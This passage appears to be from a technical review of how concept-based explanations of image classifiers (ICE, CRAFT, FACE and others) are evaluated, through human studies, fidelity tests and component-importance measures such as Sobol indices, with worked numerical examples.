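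Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, compared several concept methods on PASCAL-Parts, all using a ResNet-50. The average overlap with the labelled parts was 0.115 for ICE and 0.065 for CRAFT, the two methods based on NMF. MCD, which represents a concept as a space of several dimensions, scored 0.149, and their own method, CAVE, scored 0.152. These figures aren't comparable with those of Collins and colleagues, who scored each component against all the parts it covered.

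Pham and colleagues also measured how widely each concept spread over different parts, where lower is better. CRAFT scored 0.483, CAVE 0.636, MCD 0.725 and ICE 0.983. CRAFT's components therefore kept most closely to a single part, although they overlapped least with the labelled parts. Maps that highlight small patches would produce both results, because a small patch can lie entirely within a head and still cover little of it. An analyst who wants to know what a component refers to might prefer such a map despite its low overlap.

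The comparison with CAVE is also uneven. Pham and colleagues built CAVE to be an interpretable classifier, and training it requires labels for the position of each object. ICE and CRAFT have to explain whatever an ordinary network has learned.

Some researchers treat agreement with labels as a substitute for asking people. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls it an implicit human evaluation, because people produced the labels in Broden, and reports no experiment with participants. This saves a lot of work, but annotators outline only what they are asked to. Pham and colleagues give the example of a network that learned "wheel" when the annotators had labelled rims and tyres separately. The wheel component would get a worse purity score, although anyone looking at its map would recognise a wheel.

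### Matching an image to a component

Zhang and colleagues tested recognition with 157 participants recruited online. In each trial, participants saw an image with one region highlighted and five candidate components from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. They chose the component that the highlighted region belonged to, then described each candidate in one or two words. They practised on five images before being tested on 15.

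Zhang and colleagues repeated the study in three settings: ResNet50 and Inception-V3 with ImageNet photographs, and ResNet50 with photographs of birds. In each setting, separate groups saw components from NMF, clustering or PCA, so there were nine groups with about 17 people in each. The last column gives the p value for the difference between NMF and clustering, meaning the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were equally easy to match:

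| Setting | NMF (%) | Clustering (%) | PCA (%) | p, NMF and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 | 0.019 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 | 1.00 |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001 in each), but significantly better than clustering only for Inception-V3. NMF and clustering may still differ in recognisability in the other two settings, because a test with groups of 17 could easily miss a real difference of eight percentage points.

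Guessing would give 20 per cent on average. Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below that, which slightly inflates the results. If the score was out of the 15 test images, the rule would exclude about 40 per cent of people who guessed every answer, and the remaining guessers would average about 27 per cent. Even the PCA groups scored higher than 27 per cent.

PCA may have done badly partly because of the way Zhang and colleagues displayed it. With NMF, a location without the component has a weight of zero and usually stays below their highlighting threshold of 0.5 on the rescaled map. With PCA, a weight of zero means that the location is average in that direction. If the most negative and most positive weights are equally large, zero becomes 0.5 after rescaling, so the map highlights every location above the average. A display that showed both ends of each PCA direction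 might have been easier to understand.

The p values also don't account for the choice of test components. They describe how much the results might vary with other participants, but each group saw only 15 components. All three methods were tested on the same classes but with different target components and images. If one method happened to get easier targets, everyone in its group would have scored higher, and adding more participants would not have corrected this.

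### Describing a component in words

To measure whether participants agreed on what a component was, Zhang and colleagues converted the participants' descriptions into word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. They then averaged the similarity over all pairs of participants. The average similarity for NMF, clustering and PCA was 0.59, 0.56 and 0.52 with ResNet50 on ImageNet, and 0.57, 0.53 and 0.49 with Inception-V3. The differences between methods were not significant for either network. PCA did significantly worse only in the bird study, where it scored 0.59 and the other two methods both scored 0.70.

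The descriptions differed surprisingly little, given that NMF's components were almost twice as easy to match as PCA's in the first setting. The measure may not be very sensitive. All the candidates in a trial came from the same class, so participants looking at dogs could write "dog ear" and "dog tail" and still get a fairly high similarity from the shared word. Participants may also agree on the most obvious thing in the examples, even if it isn't what the component represents.

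Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, the PCA group was 78.3 per cent confident on average and 37.8 per cent accurate. The NMF group was about as confident, at 77.7 per cent, and nearly twice as accurate. With Inception-V3, the PCA group was more confident than the NMF group but made many more mistakes. Analysts who feel sure they understand a component should therefore test that understanding on images that were not used to name it.

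### Finding the intruder

Fel and colleagues tested the components of *CRAFT* on 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who did not. Participants saw five image crops at a time, four from one component and one from another component of the same class, and had to find the odd one out. Each person answered 15 questions about components and 15 about the sub-concepts that the method gets by factorising again at an earlier layer.

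Experts were 70.2 per cent accurate with components and 74.8 per cent accurate with sub-concepts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Lay people's accuracy rose from 61.1 to 67.0 per cent, which was just significant (p = 0.043). All four figures are far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so the crops in a group had something visible in common. The case for the extra factorisation is weaker, because the gains were only five or six percentage points.

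A second experiment seems to support it more strongly, but almost any sensible way of dividing a component's crops into smaller groups would produce a similar result. Fel and colleagues showed participants a crop that belonged to both a component and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which of the two groups it fitted better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1 per cent of the time and lay people 75.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If someone split a mixed pile of crops by colour, a green crop would also fit better with the green ones than with the whole pile, even if the split had nothing to do with the network.

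Participants can also find an intruder without recognising the concept. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a study of 72 people that used a different kind of model. In one of its questions, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the participant thought the concept was about species or colour. The study also asked people to name concepts, and to write "no pattern" if they couldn't. This option is useful because people who have to give a name will usually give one, even if they see no pattern.

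Fel and colleagues did not compare NMF with another factorisation in either experiment. Their results suggest that people can see what NMF components have in common, but not that other methods would do worse. The study by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence on how the methods compare.

### Predicting the network's answers

Recognising a component is only useful if it helps someone understand the network. Fel and colleagues tested whether it does, using a method that Julien Colin, Fel and others had developed earlier. Participants studied five images, each with the network's prediction and an explanation of it. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without explanations. After three rounds, the researchers divided the participants' average accuracy by that of people who had seen only the images and predictions. This *utility score* is above 1 if the explanations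 improved people's predictions and below 1 if they made them worse.

There were three tasks. The first used photographs of huskies and wolves from an earlier experiment, in which a classifier had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. The second used leaves, which untrained people find hard to tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, to see whether explanations helped people understand the network's mistakes. The scores were:

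| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, components and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, components only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best of six heat-map methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The heat-map methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, without separating them into concepts. On huskies and wolves, CRAFT helped participants predict the network's output much better than any of these methods did. Participants were correct 62 per cent of the time without explanations and 94 per cent of the time with CRAFT. The CRAFT score was considerably lower when its maps were left out.

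On leaves, CRAFT's advantage over the best heat map was only about one percentage point of accuracy, too small to mean much. On foxes, CRAFT reduced accuracy from 60 to 52 per cent, barely better than chance. No other explanation method beat the baseline on foxes either. People may have learned to recognise components that appeared on both kinds of fox and inferred the wrong rule from them.

Each version of CRAFT had only 22 to 32 participants. Fel and colleagues list new participants only for CRAFT and ACE, so the baseline and heat-map scores appear to come from the earlier study. If the two groups of participants differed in attention or experience, some of the 1.53 could be due to that difference rather than to the explanations.

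In a later study, *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did not reproduce the benefit. They recruited participants for all the conditions together, analysed the answers of 465 people, and replaced the leaves with otters and beavers. CRAFT's utility scores were 0.89 for huskies and wolves, 1.00 for otters and beavers, and 0.92 for foxes. On huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw none.

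This result differs greatly from 94 per cent, and neither study identifies the cause. Geng and colleagues adapted the datasets and recruited through a different website. Like Fel and colleagues with CRAFT, they were also promoting their own method, which scored 1.25, 1.10 and 0.98. They criticised the earlier statistical tests for assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so scores bunch up at the top when many people do well. Geng and colleagues therefore used tests that don't make this assumption.

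The two studies agree about foxes. CRAFT scored below 1 in both, and no method improved on the baseline. Their results for huskies and wolves conflict, so it is unclear whether CRAFT reliably helps people detect a biased network. The best way to settle this would be a study that uses the original images and is run by researchers with no stake in any of the methods.

### Strong examples and untrained networks

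All these human experiments illustrated components with high-weight examples. Zhang and colleagues also took each test image from the 10 per cent that contained the target component most strongly, so that participants would not have to look for something that wasn't there. This is a reasonable way to test whether a component's strongest examples are consistent, but it provides little evidence about the weaker ones.

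Suppose a component has a weight of 4 in 50 crops of wheels and a weight of 0.5 in 2,000 crops of fences, faces and lettering. Participants would see only wheels and would name the component correctly every time, yet the wheels would account for only a sixth of its total weight. The same problem arises with single neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* describes experiments that showed people the nine images with the strongest responses and the nine with the weakest. An experiment that drew its examples from the whole range of weights would show how low the weight can be before the name stops applying.

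A component can also be easy to recognise without reflecting anything the network learned. Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights and found that its components for "chain saw" grouped the crops mainly by colour. They took this as a good sign because the components differed so much from a trained network's. But people would probably find it easy to spot a brown crop among four green ones. Running the intruder test on the untrained network would show how much of the 61 to 75 per cent accuracy could come from colour alone.

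Even a component that the network did learn may not affect a particular prediction. The earlier example had the components m₁ = (2, 1, 0) and m₂ = (0, 1, 2). If the head scores a class by multiplying the three channels by 1, −2 and 3 and adding the results, one unit of m₁ adds 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 to the score, and one unit of m₂ adds 0 − 2 + 6 = 4. So if m₁ is "wheel", it has no effect on this class's score, even if people recognise it perfectly and its map fits every wheel in the pictures.

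A component that nobody can name may also be essential to a prediction. *FACE* points out that networks can use cues that people don't understand, because training only rewards them for reducing their errors. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's components are hard to define, and that people may then read their own expectations into the examples. They suggest using automatic image captions to describe the crops, but a caption could be just as misleading if it names something that all the crops contain but the network doesn't use.

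## How much of the prediction survives the factorisation?

A factorisation leaves a residual, and the network may need that part of the activations for its prediction. To check, an analyst runs the head on both the original activations A and the reconstruction WM, then compares the outputs. The closer the outputs are, the higher the *fidelity* of the factorisation. The test needs no participants, but it covers all the components together, so it can't show which of them matter.

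Zhang and colleagues proposed two measures of fidelity for ICE. The first is the share of images that keep the label the network originally gave them. The second is the relative error of the class score, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the original and new scores over all images, divided by the sum of the absolute original scores. Both sums use the scores before the *softmax*, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities.

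Suppose three images have class scores of 10, 8 and 2, and their reconstructions score 9, 7.2 and 1.8. The differences add up to 2 and the original scores to 20, so the relative error is 10 per cent. If another class scores 1.9 on the third image both before and after reconstruction, that image's label changes. The other two images keep their labels if all other classes score much lower, so two-thirds of the labels stay the same.

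When the head consists of global average pooling and a linear layer, the error has a simple form. The original score of an image is

score = w̄Mf + r̄f + b,

where w̄ is the average of the image's weights over its locations, r̄ is the average of its residuals, f lists the head's weight for each channel when it scores this class, and b is a constant. Running the head on the reconstruction gives w̄Mf + b, so the score loses exactly r̄f. An error at one location can cancel an opposite error at another, and an error in a channel with a head weight of zero has no effect.

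### Why a small reconstruction error is not enough

The squared error takes no account of f. Suppose the pooled value of one channel varies by 10 from image to image, and that of another by only 1, but the head relies mainly on the second:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | 10 | 1 |
| Share of the squared variation | 99% | 1% |
| Head weight | 0.01 | 5 |
| Shift in the score if the channel is lost | 0.1 | 5 |

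With a single component, the factorisation minimises squared error by keeping the first channel, which hardly affects the prediction. It would then reproduce 99 per cent of the squared variation but miss nearly everything the head uses. A factorisation that kept only the second channel would have a very large squared error but preserve the score almost perfectly.

*FACE* similarly argues that a low squared error gives no control over the prediction, which is too strong for a trained network because its head weights are fixed. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, point out that a small reconstruction error limits the change in the scores when the head reads only pooled activations. The change can't exceed the length of r̄ times the length of f. In the example this limit is 5, and losing the second channel reaches it.

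The limit is reassuring only if the residual is tiny. In Fel and colleagues' tests on ResNet50, NMF left about 32 per cent of the squared norm unexplained. The prediction may survive a residual that large, but an analyst has to run the head on the reconstructed activations to find out.

### PCA preserves the prediction best

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on two ResNet50 networks, one trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the other on 200 species of birds. They factorised the last convolutional layer separately for each class, with k from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, and tested the components on images outside the probing set. PCA had the highest fidelity on both measures, NMF came close, and clustering did worst. All three improved as k grew, but NMF fell further behind PCA.

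Zhang and colleagues also treated the reconstruction and the head together as a new classifier and compared its labels with the correct ones. With 30 or more components, PCA and NMF reduced accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent. The researchers suggest that users who need accurate explanations could accept this loss and use the approximation instead of the original network. The components would then explain the deployed classifier exactly.

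The label tests considered only the top five classes as candidates. This makes them easier, because the label predicted from a reconstruction can't be any of the other 995 ImageNet classes. The original network probably supplied the five candidates, in which case the approximation couldn't fully replace it.

PCA does well here despite its poor results in the human study. Both results can hold because rotating the PCA directions within their subspace changes neither the fidelity nor the squared error. Low fidelity shows that the components have lost something the network uses, but even when fidelity is high, the individual components may not be meaningful.

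### How demanding is the test?

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) argues that this kind of test makes the explanation look more faithful than it is. A reader sees a few components and their importance scores, and has to work out from these why the network gave its label. The test multiplies W by M and passes the result through the network's own head, which the reader can't do mentally. It also ignores the importance scores, so it would give the same result if they were all wrong. And it checks only the predicted or true class, so it can miss large changes in the scores of the other classes.

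They propose replacing the head with a simple weighted sum of the concepts and measuring the error over all classes. As a check, they gradually randomised the explanations, which should lower any sensible measure of fidelity, and only their own measure passed. The reconstruction test can fail here in an extreme case. If k equals the number of channels and the weights can be negative, any set of linearly independent directions reproduces A exactly, so even random directions would have perfect fidelity.

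Factorising one class at a time makes it even easier to preserve the label. If the class is rabbits, every NMF reconstruction is a sum of patterns from rabbit pictures, so the head will probably classify even a crude reconstruction as a rabbit. Replacing every activation pixel with the class average might also preserve most of the labels.

Later results fit this suspicion. Akash and colleagues tested 25 components per class on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34 and on 364 Places365 scene classes with ResNet50. ICE preserved 99.7 per cent of the ImageNet labels and 99.5 per cent of the scene labels, while CRAFT preserved 97.6 and 94.7 per cent. Scores this close to 100 make it hard to tell good components from mediocre ones.

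In their own method, a language model proposes 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears". CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, then scores how well each phrase fits each location. These scores serve as W, and the algorithm fits only M. For a new image, it keeps M and solves for the weights as usual. The method preserved 100 per cent of the labels to the precision reported, even with ten components per class, and so did ordinary NMF with 25. If components built around a language model's guesses can preserve the labels, unchanged labels are weak evidence that the components are the network's own concepts.

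### Adding the prediction to the objective

Unlike ICE and CRAFT, *FACE* includes the prediction in the fit. Let p be the class probabilities that the head computes from the original activations, and q those it computes from the reconstruction. The method minimises

½‖A − WM‖² + λ · KL(p‖q),

with no negative entries in W or M. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of p × log(p/q) over the classes. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The analyst chooses λ, which sets how much the prediction counts compared with the squared error.

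For example, if p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the divergence is about 0.085. The probability of the first class has dropped by 0.2, but it is still the most likely class, so the label measure would record no change. The divergence also covers the classes the network did not choose, which addresses one of Kumar and Ahuja's complaints.

The rows of A are pooled crops of 64 by 64 pixels, as in CRAFT. The optimisation uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts its step sizes automatically. Fitting one class of 1,500 images took about 26 seconds on an older graphics card. The paper proves that the loss converges if the steps are small enough, but the proof is for ordinary gradient steps and doesn't directly cover Adam.

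Two theoretical arguments support the added term. One uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total change in the probabilities:

Σ|p − q| ≤ √(2 · KL(p‖q)).

In the example the total change is 0.4, and the limit is 0.41. The inequality holds for any two sets of probabilities, including those from ICE or CRAFT. It converts a measured divergence into a limit on the change, but does not guarantee that the divergence will be small. On ImageNet, FACE reached a divergence of 0.220 with ResNet-34, which gives a limit of 0.66, so up to a third of the probability could have moved from one class to another.

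The other argument is that the term makes the softmax almost linear near the reconstruction, so that changing a weight has a predictable effect. This doesn't follow, because the softmax is a fixed function and the closeness of two outputs doesn't determine how sharply it curves around them. Even a perfect reconstruction, with a divergence of zero, would leave the curvature unchanged.

### What FACE achieved

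The experiments covered ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, a smaller network. They used 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five classes of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 4,000 from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. For CelebA, the networks had to distinguish black hair, blond hair, grey hair and hats. The original network classified every image correctly. The averages over five runs were:

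| Network and images | Squared error: ICE | CRAFT | FACE | Divergence: ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
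| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.135 | 0.247 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

FACE had the lowest divergence in every row, and ICE the lowest squared error. This confirms on real networks that a better reconstruction doesn't always give a better prediction. FACE also preserved every label in the classes tested with ResNet-34, while CRAFT preserved only 40 per cent for COCO's "train" class. For pictures of English springers, all three methods preserved the labels, but ICE and CRAFT shifted the probabilities much more than FACE did.

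FACE also scored highest when the experimenters removed the most important components one at a time, or added them back. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the deletion scores were 0.891 for FACE, 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE, and the insertion scores were 0.969, 0.932 and 0.908. These scores depend both on the components and on how well a method ranks them.

FACE's advantage in preserving labels nearly disappears in the larger test by Akash and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *FACE*. FACE preserved 99.8 per cent of labels on ImageNet, against 99.7 for ICE, and 99.4 per cent on Places365, against 99.5 for ICE. The table above is better evidence for FACE, because the divergence can detect changes in the prediction that don't change the label.

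### Is the added term responsible?

It is less clear that the added term produced these gains. *FACE* reports the divergence on 10,000 ImageNet images for a wide range of λ:

| λ | Divergence | Total change in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 | 0.532 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.713 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 0.466 | 0.769 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 | 1.545 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.867 | 1.580 |

At λ = 10⁻²⁵, the term is effectively switched off. Raising λ to 10⁻⁵, the value chosen for ImageNet and COCO in the experiments on the number of components, left the results unchanged to three decimal places. This is expected because at 10⁻⁵ the term adds only about 0.000003 to the loss, tens of thousands of times less than the squared error, even if both are averages.

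Larger values of λ made the divergence worse, which can't happen if the optimisation finds the best fit. Let E and K be the squared-error term and the divergence of the best fit at λ, and let E′ and K′ be those at a larger λ′. Each fit is the best for its own λ, so

E + λK ≤ E′ + λK′ and E′ + λ′K′ ≤ E + λ′K.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)K′ ≤ (λ′ − λ)K, so K′ can't exceed K. The runs with larger λ must therefore have failed to reach the best fit, unless the table measures the divergence on different images from those used in the fit. The paper's explanation, that matching the probabilities of 1,000 classes is difficult, also suggests that the optimisation fell short.

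The choice of starting values may account for much of the difference between the methods. In the "golf" test, starting from NNDSVD cut the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. That change in divergence is larger than any gap between methods in the main results. CRAFT's squared errors are also suspicious, because they exceed FACE's in four of the six settings. CRAFT minimises only the squared error, so its best fit on the same rows could not have a larger squared error than FACE's.

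There is some evidence that the term helps. Replacing it with a penalty on changes in the raw scores raised the divergence on ImageNet from 0.220 to 0.315, which is hard to explain if the term does nothing. But the table above gives 0.302 rather than 0.220 for what seems to be the same setting. On CelebA the chosen λ was 10⁵, large enough to matter, and the deletion and insertion scores kept improving up to about that value. So the term probably helps with a few classes, but its benefit on ImageNet is doubtful. A comparison with λ set to zero and everything else unchanged would settle this.

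### What fitting to the prediction can cost

FACE gives up some accuracy in reproducing the activations. On CelebA with ResNet-34, its squared error was two and a half times that of ICE. With only four classes, matching the prediction also constrains the reconstruction only weakly. The head takes 512 pooled channels as input, but the four probabilities add up to 1 and so contain only three independent numbers. A reconstruction could therefore change in 509 directions without affecting the added term. For example, the term would be zero if the reconstruction had too little hair and too much forehead, and the two errors cancelled in the scores. ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave much less room for such errors.

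Kumar and Ahuja note that a linear head already has the form of a concept explanation. The direction of f can serve as the concept and the length of f as its importance, and multiplying the two by an activation gives the exact class score, apart from the constant b. In the limit, one component per class would be perfectly faithful, but it would only restate that the network classifies the image as a rabbit, without identifying ears or fur. NMF can't return f if f has negative entries, but a strong penalty could still pull the components away from recurring parts and towards whatever separates the classes.

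*FACE* reports no experiment with participants, which it lists as a limitation, so it is unknown whether people find such components harder to recognise. Akash and colleagues write that FACE can absorb any direction that matters to the decision, including ones that nobody can interpret. They use this to explain why FACE beat their own method on deletion, by 0.939 to 0.902 on ImageNet, but they didn't test the explanation with people either.

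Fidelity is also no longer an independent check once it is part of the objective, because a low divergence on the probing set may only show that the optimisation worked. *FACE* appears to fit and evaluate on the same thousand images per class, whereas Zhang and colleagues used separate images. An analyst who fits components to the prediction should measure fidelity on images that were not used for fitting.

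### Replacing the head with a decision tree

Another approach is to keep the components and replace the head with a model that a person can follow. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, did this with ICE. They averaged each component's weights over the image, which gives k numbers per image, and trained a decision tree to predict the network's label from them. Each split in the tree compares the amount of one component in the image with a threshold. In one example with four species, the first split uses a component that highlights yellow bodies, and a few more splits lead to "Canada warbler".

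The tests used ResNet50 and the bird photographs, with 4 to 14 species and 5 to 30 components. Mutahar and Miller limited the tree to ten successive questions, because deeper trees were hardly more accurate. On average across all the settings, the tree agreed with the network on 78.7 per cent of images, compared with 88.9 per cent for the original linear version of ICE. But with only five components, the tree's agreement stayed above 50 per cent, while the linear version's fell to 20 per cent or lower as the number of species grew.

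That last comparison is uneven because the tree was trained on the network's labels, while the linear version reused the network's head weights. Training a linear model on the same k numbers would show how much of the tree's advantage came from training. It would probably also leave the tree further behind overall.

The deficit is unsurprising, because the head adds up evidence from all the components, whereas the tree tests one component at a time. If the network predicts a species whenever the weights of two components add up to more than 1, the tree has to approximate this rule with many thresholds, and it will be wrong near the boundary. The tree's tests are easy to follow, but they aren't how the network makes its predictions.

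Mutahar and Miller asked 70 participants to predict which of four species the network would choose for each of six photographs. Those given the tree were right 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for those given the linear explanation (p = 0.02, one-sided test for an advantage of the tree). Part of the benefit may come from the layout, because the tree showed all four species in one diagram, while participants with the linear explanation had to go through them one by one. A tree can also guide people to the network's answer only when the two agree, and in the computational tests they disagreed on about a fifth of the images.

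## Which components drive a decision?

Fel and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that an analyst may need a "grass" component to reproduce the activations for pictures of a St Bernard, even though the network may not use the grass to recognise the dog. The analyst therefore needs a measure of each component's *importance* to the network's decision.

### Dividing a score among the components

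When the head consists of global average pooling and a linear layer, the class score divides exactly among the components. The previous section gave the score as w̄Mf + r̄f + b, where f holds the head's channel weights for the class. Written out for each component, this is

score = w̄₁(m₁·f) + … + w̄_k(m_k·f) + r̄·f + b.

The term w̄ⱼ(mⱼ·f) is the *contribution* of component j. The residual contributes r̄·f, which belongs to no component.

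In the running example, m₁ = (2, 1, 0) and m₂ = (0, 1, 2) have average weights of 1 and 0.5 over the four locations. Suppose f = (1, 0, −1) and b = 0. Then m₁·f = 2 and m₂·f = −2. Multiplying these by the average weights gives contributions of 2 and −1, which add up to a score of 1. There is no residual, so the average activation pixel (2, 1.5, 1) gives the same score.

Zhang and colleagues measure a component's importance by mⱼ·f. This value is the same for every image, which makes it convenient for describing a class, but it depends on the component's length. Doubling m₁ and halving its weights raises m₁·f from 2 to 4 but leaves the contribution at 2. Even a component with a large mⱼ·f has no effect on an image that doesn't contain it.

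A component can contribute a lot to one class score without influencing which class the network chooses. Suppose a second class has channel weights (1, 0, −2). Its score is 0, with contributions of 2 from m₁ and −2 from m₂. The first class wins by one point. Since m₁ adds 2 to both scores, the whole margin comes from m₂, which lowers both scores but lowers the first by less. To explain why a network chose one class over another, an analyst should therefore use the difference between the two classes' channel weights as f.

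The division of the score among components is exact, but it depends on the factorisation. An earlier section gave two pairs of components that fit the same pixels perfectly. The first pair is p₁ = (2, 1, 1) and p₂ = (1, 1, 2), and the second is q₁ = (3, 1, 0) and q₂ = (0, 1, 3). With f = (1, 0, −1), the pixel (2, 1, 1) scores 1. In the first factorisation, p₁ contributes 1 and p₂ contributes 0. In the second, q₁ contributes 2 and q₂ contributes −1. For the same network and image, an analyst would report one supporting concept using the first factorisation, but one supporting and one opposing concept using the second.

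### Slopes at earlier layers

If the head contains further convolutional layers, the effect of a component depends on what else is in the image. TCAV handles this with a *directional derivative*, which is the slope of the class score when the activations move slightly in the direction of a component. Zhang and colleagues estimate it at each activation pixel a as

[h(a + εm) − h(a − εm)] / 2ε,

where h is the head's score for the class and ε is a very small number, and then average over the pixels. TCAV itself keeps only the share of images in which the slope is positive. With a linear head, the slope is the same in every image, so this share is either 0 or 1 and can't rank the components that support a class.

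In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues object that the gradients of large vision networks are noisy, and that they get noisier the further the layer is from the output. A head with ReLUs is piecewise linear, and its slope can jump where two pieces meet, so the slope at a point may describe only a tiny region around it.

Slopes can mislead even without noise. Suppose a class score rises by one point as the weight of a "wheel" component increases from 0 to 1, and then stays level. In an image where the weight is 2, the slope is zero, but removing the component would lower the score by one point.

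*Occlusion*, which removes one component at a time, would catch this case but miss others. Suppose the score equals the larger of two weights, "wheel" and "headlight", and both are 1. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both an importance of zero, although removing both would lower the score to 0.

### Varying all the components at once

*CRAFT* measures importance with *total Sobol indices*, which come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its output. The method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each component, called its mask, and multiplies the component's weights by it. It then rebuilds the activations from the reduced weights, runs the head and records the output Y. After many repetitions, the index of component j is

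Tⱼ = E[Var(Y | all masks except zⱼ)] / Var(Y),

where zⱼ is the component's mask, Var is the variance and E the average. The numerator is the variance that would remain, on average, if every other mask were known. A component that the head ignores has an index of 0.

The wheel and the headlight each have a total index of 0.6. Each component accounts for 0.4 of the variance by itself, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.2. The total index includes this interaction for both components, so the two indices add up to 1.2. Unlike occlusion, the method detects that both components matter, because it often fades one while the other is already weak.

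Fel and colleagues estimate the indices with the Jansen estimator, which relies on the fact that half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance. The method runs the head with one set of masks, redraws only zⱼ, runs the head again and squares the difference between the two outputs. The 2023 paper starts from 32 sets of masks. With the 25 components that *CRAFT* uses, this takes at least 32 × 26 = 832 runs of the head, which is practical because the earlier layers don't have to run again.

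The indices have no sign. With a linear head, Tⱼ is the component's squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. In the running example, the contributions of 2 and −1 become indices of 0.8 and 0.2. A reader who saw only the indices might think m₂ was weak evidence for the class, when it is evidence against it.

### Deletion and insertion

To test a ranking, the analyst removes the components from most to least important by setting their weights to zero. After each removal, the head runs on the rebuilt activations and the analyst records the class score. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. (The deletion scores of *FACE* in the previous section use the opposite convention, in which higher is better.) The insertion test starts with all weights at zero and adds the components back, most important first,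 so a larger area is better.

Fel and colleagues ran both tests on a ResNet50V2 with 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images and repeated them with five random seeds. Ordering the components by Sobol index made the scores fall faster under deletion and rise faster under insertion than ordering them by TCAV score. The same was true for components from three other factorisation methods, including PCA.

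The tests favoured Sobol indices from the start. They set components to zero, and Sobol indices measure what happens as components fade towards zero, while TCAV measures the effect of a tiny change. If the head was linear, most of the TCAV scores would also have been tied. Still, the experiment shows that Sobol indices predict the effect of removing a component better than TCAV does, and analysts usually want to know that effect.

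Removing the "head" component from a dog's activations may also leave activations unlike any that a photograph produces. The network's response to them may then be a poor guide to how it processes photographs of dogs. This problem is likely to grow as the test removes more components.

### Which measures are optimal for a linear head?

TCAV and Sobol indices are two of many importance measures. In 2023, Fel and colleagues derived seven new ones from the large family of existing *attribution methods*, which estimate how much each image pixel affects a prediction. These methods also work on components if the analyst treats the weights as the input and the head's score for W times M as the output.

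*Gradient × input* multiplies the slope by the weight. *Integrated gradients* averages the slope along a straight path from zero to the actual weights before multiplying. For the wheel component whose effect levels off at 1, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the weight of 2 gives the correct importance of 1. *RISE* removes components at random and averages the scores of the runs in which a given component is fully present. *SmoothGrad* and *VarGrad* add random noise to the weights and take the mean and the variance, respectively, of the resulting slopes.

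For a linear head, most of these measures reduce to short formulas. In the running example, they give:

| Measure | m₁ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 2 | −1 |
| RISE | 1.5 | 0 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The measures in the second row equal the contributions. Fel and colleagues give half this value for integrated gradients, but this seems to be a slip in the derivation, because the slope of a linear head is the same along the whole path. The factor of two doesn't affect the ranking. VarGrad is useless here because the slope is constant and so has no variance.

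Fel and colleagues prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal for deletion and insertion at the penultimate layer. Their proof uses matroid theory, but a simpler argument shows why. With a linear head, removing a set of components lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, so removing the n components with the largest contributions lowers it the most. Any measure that ranks components by their contributions is therefore optimal at every step.

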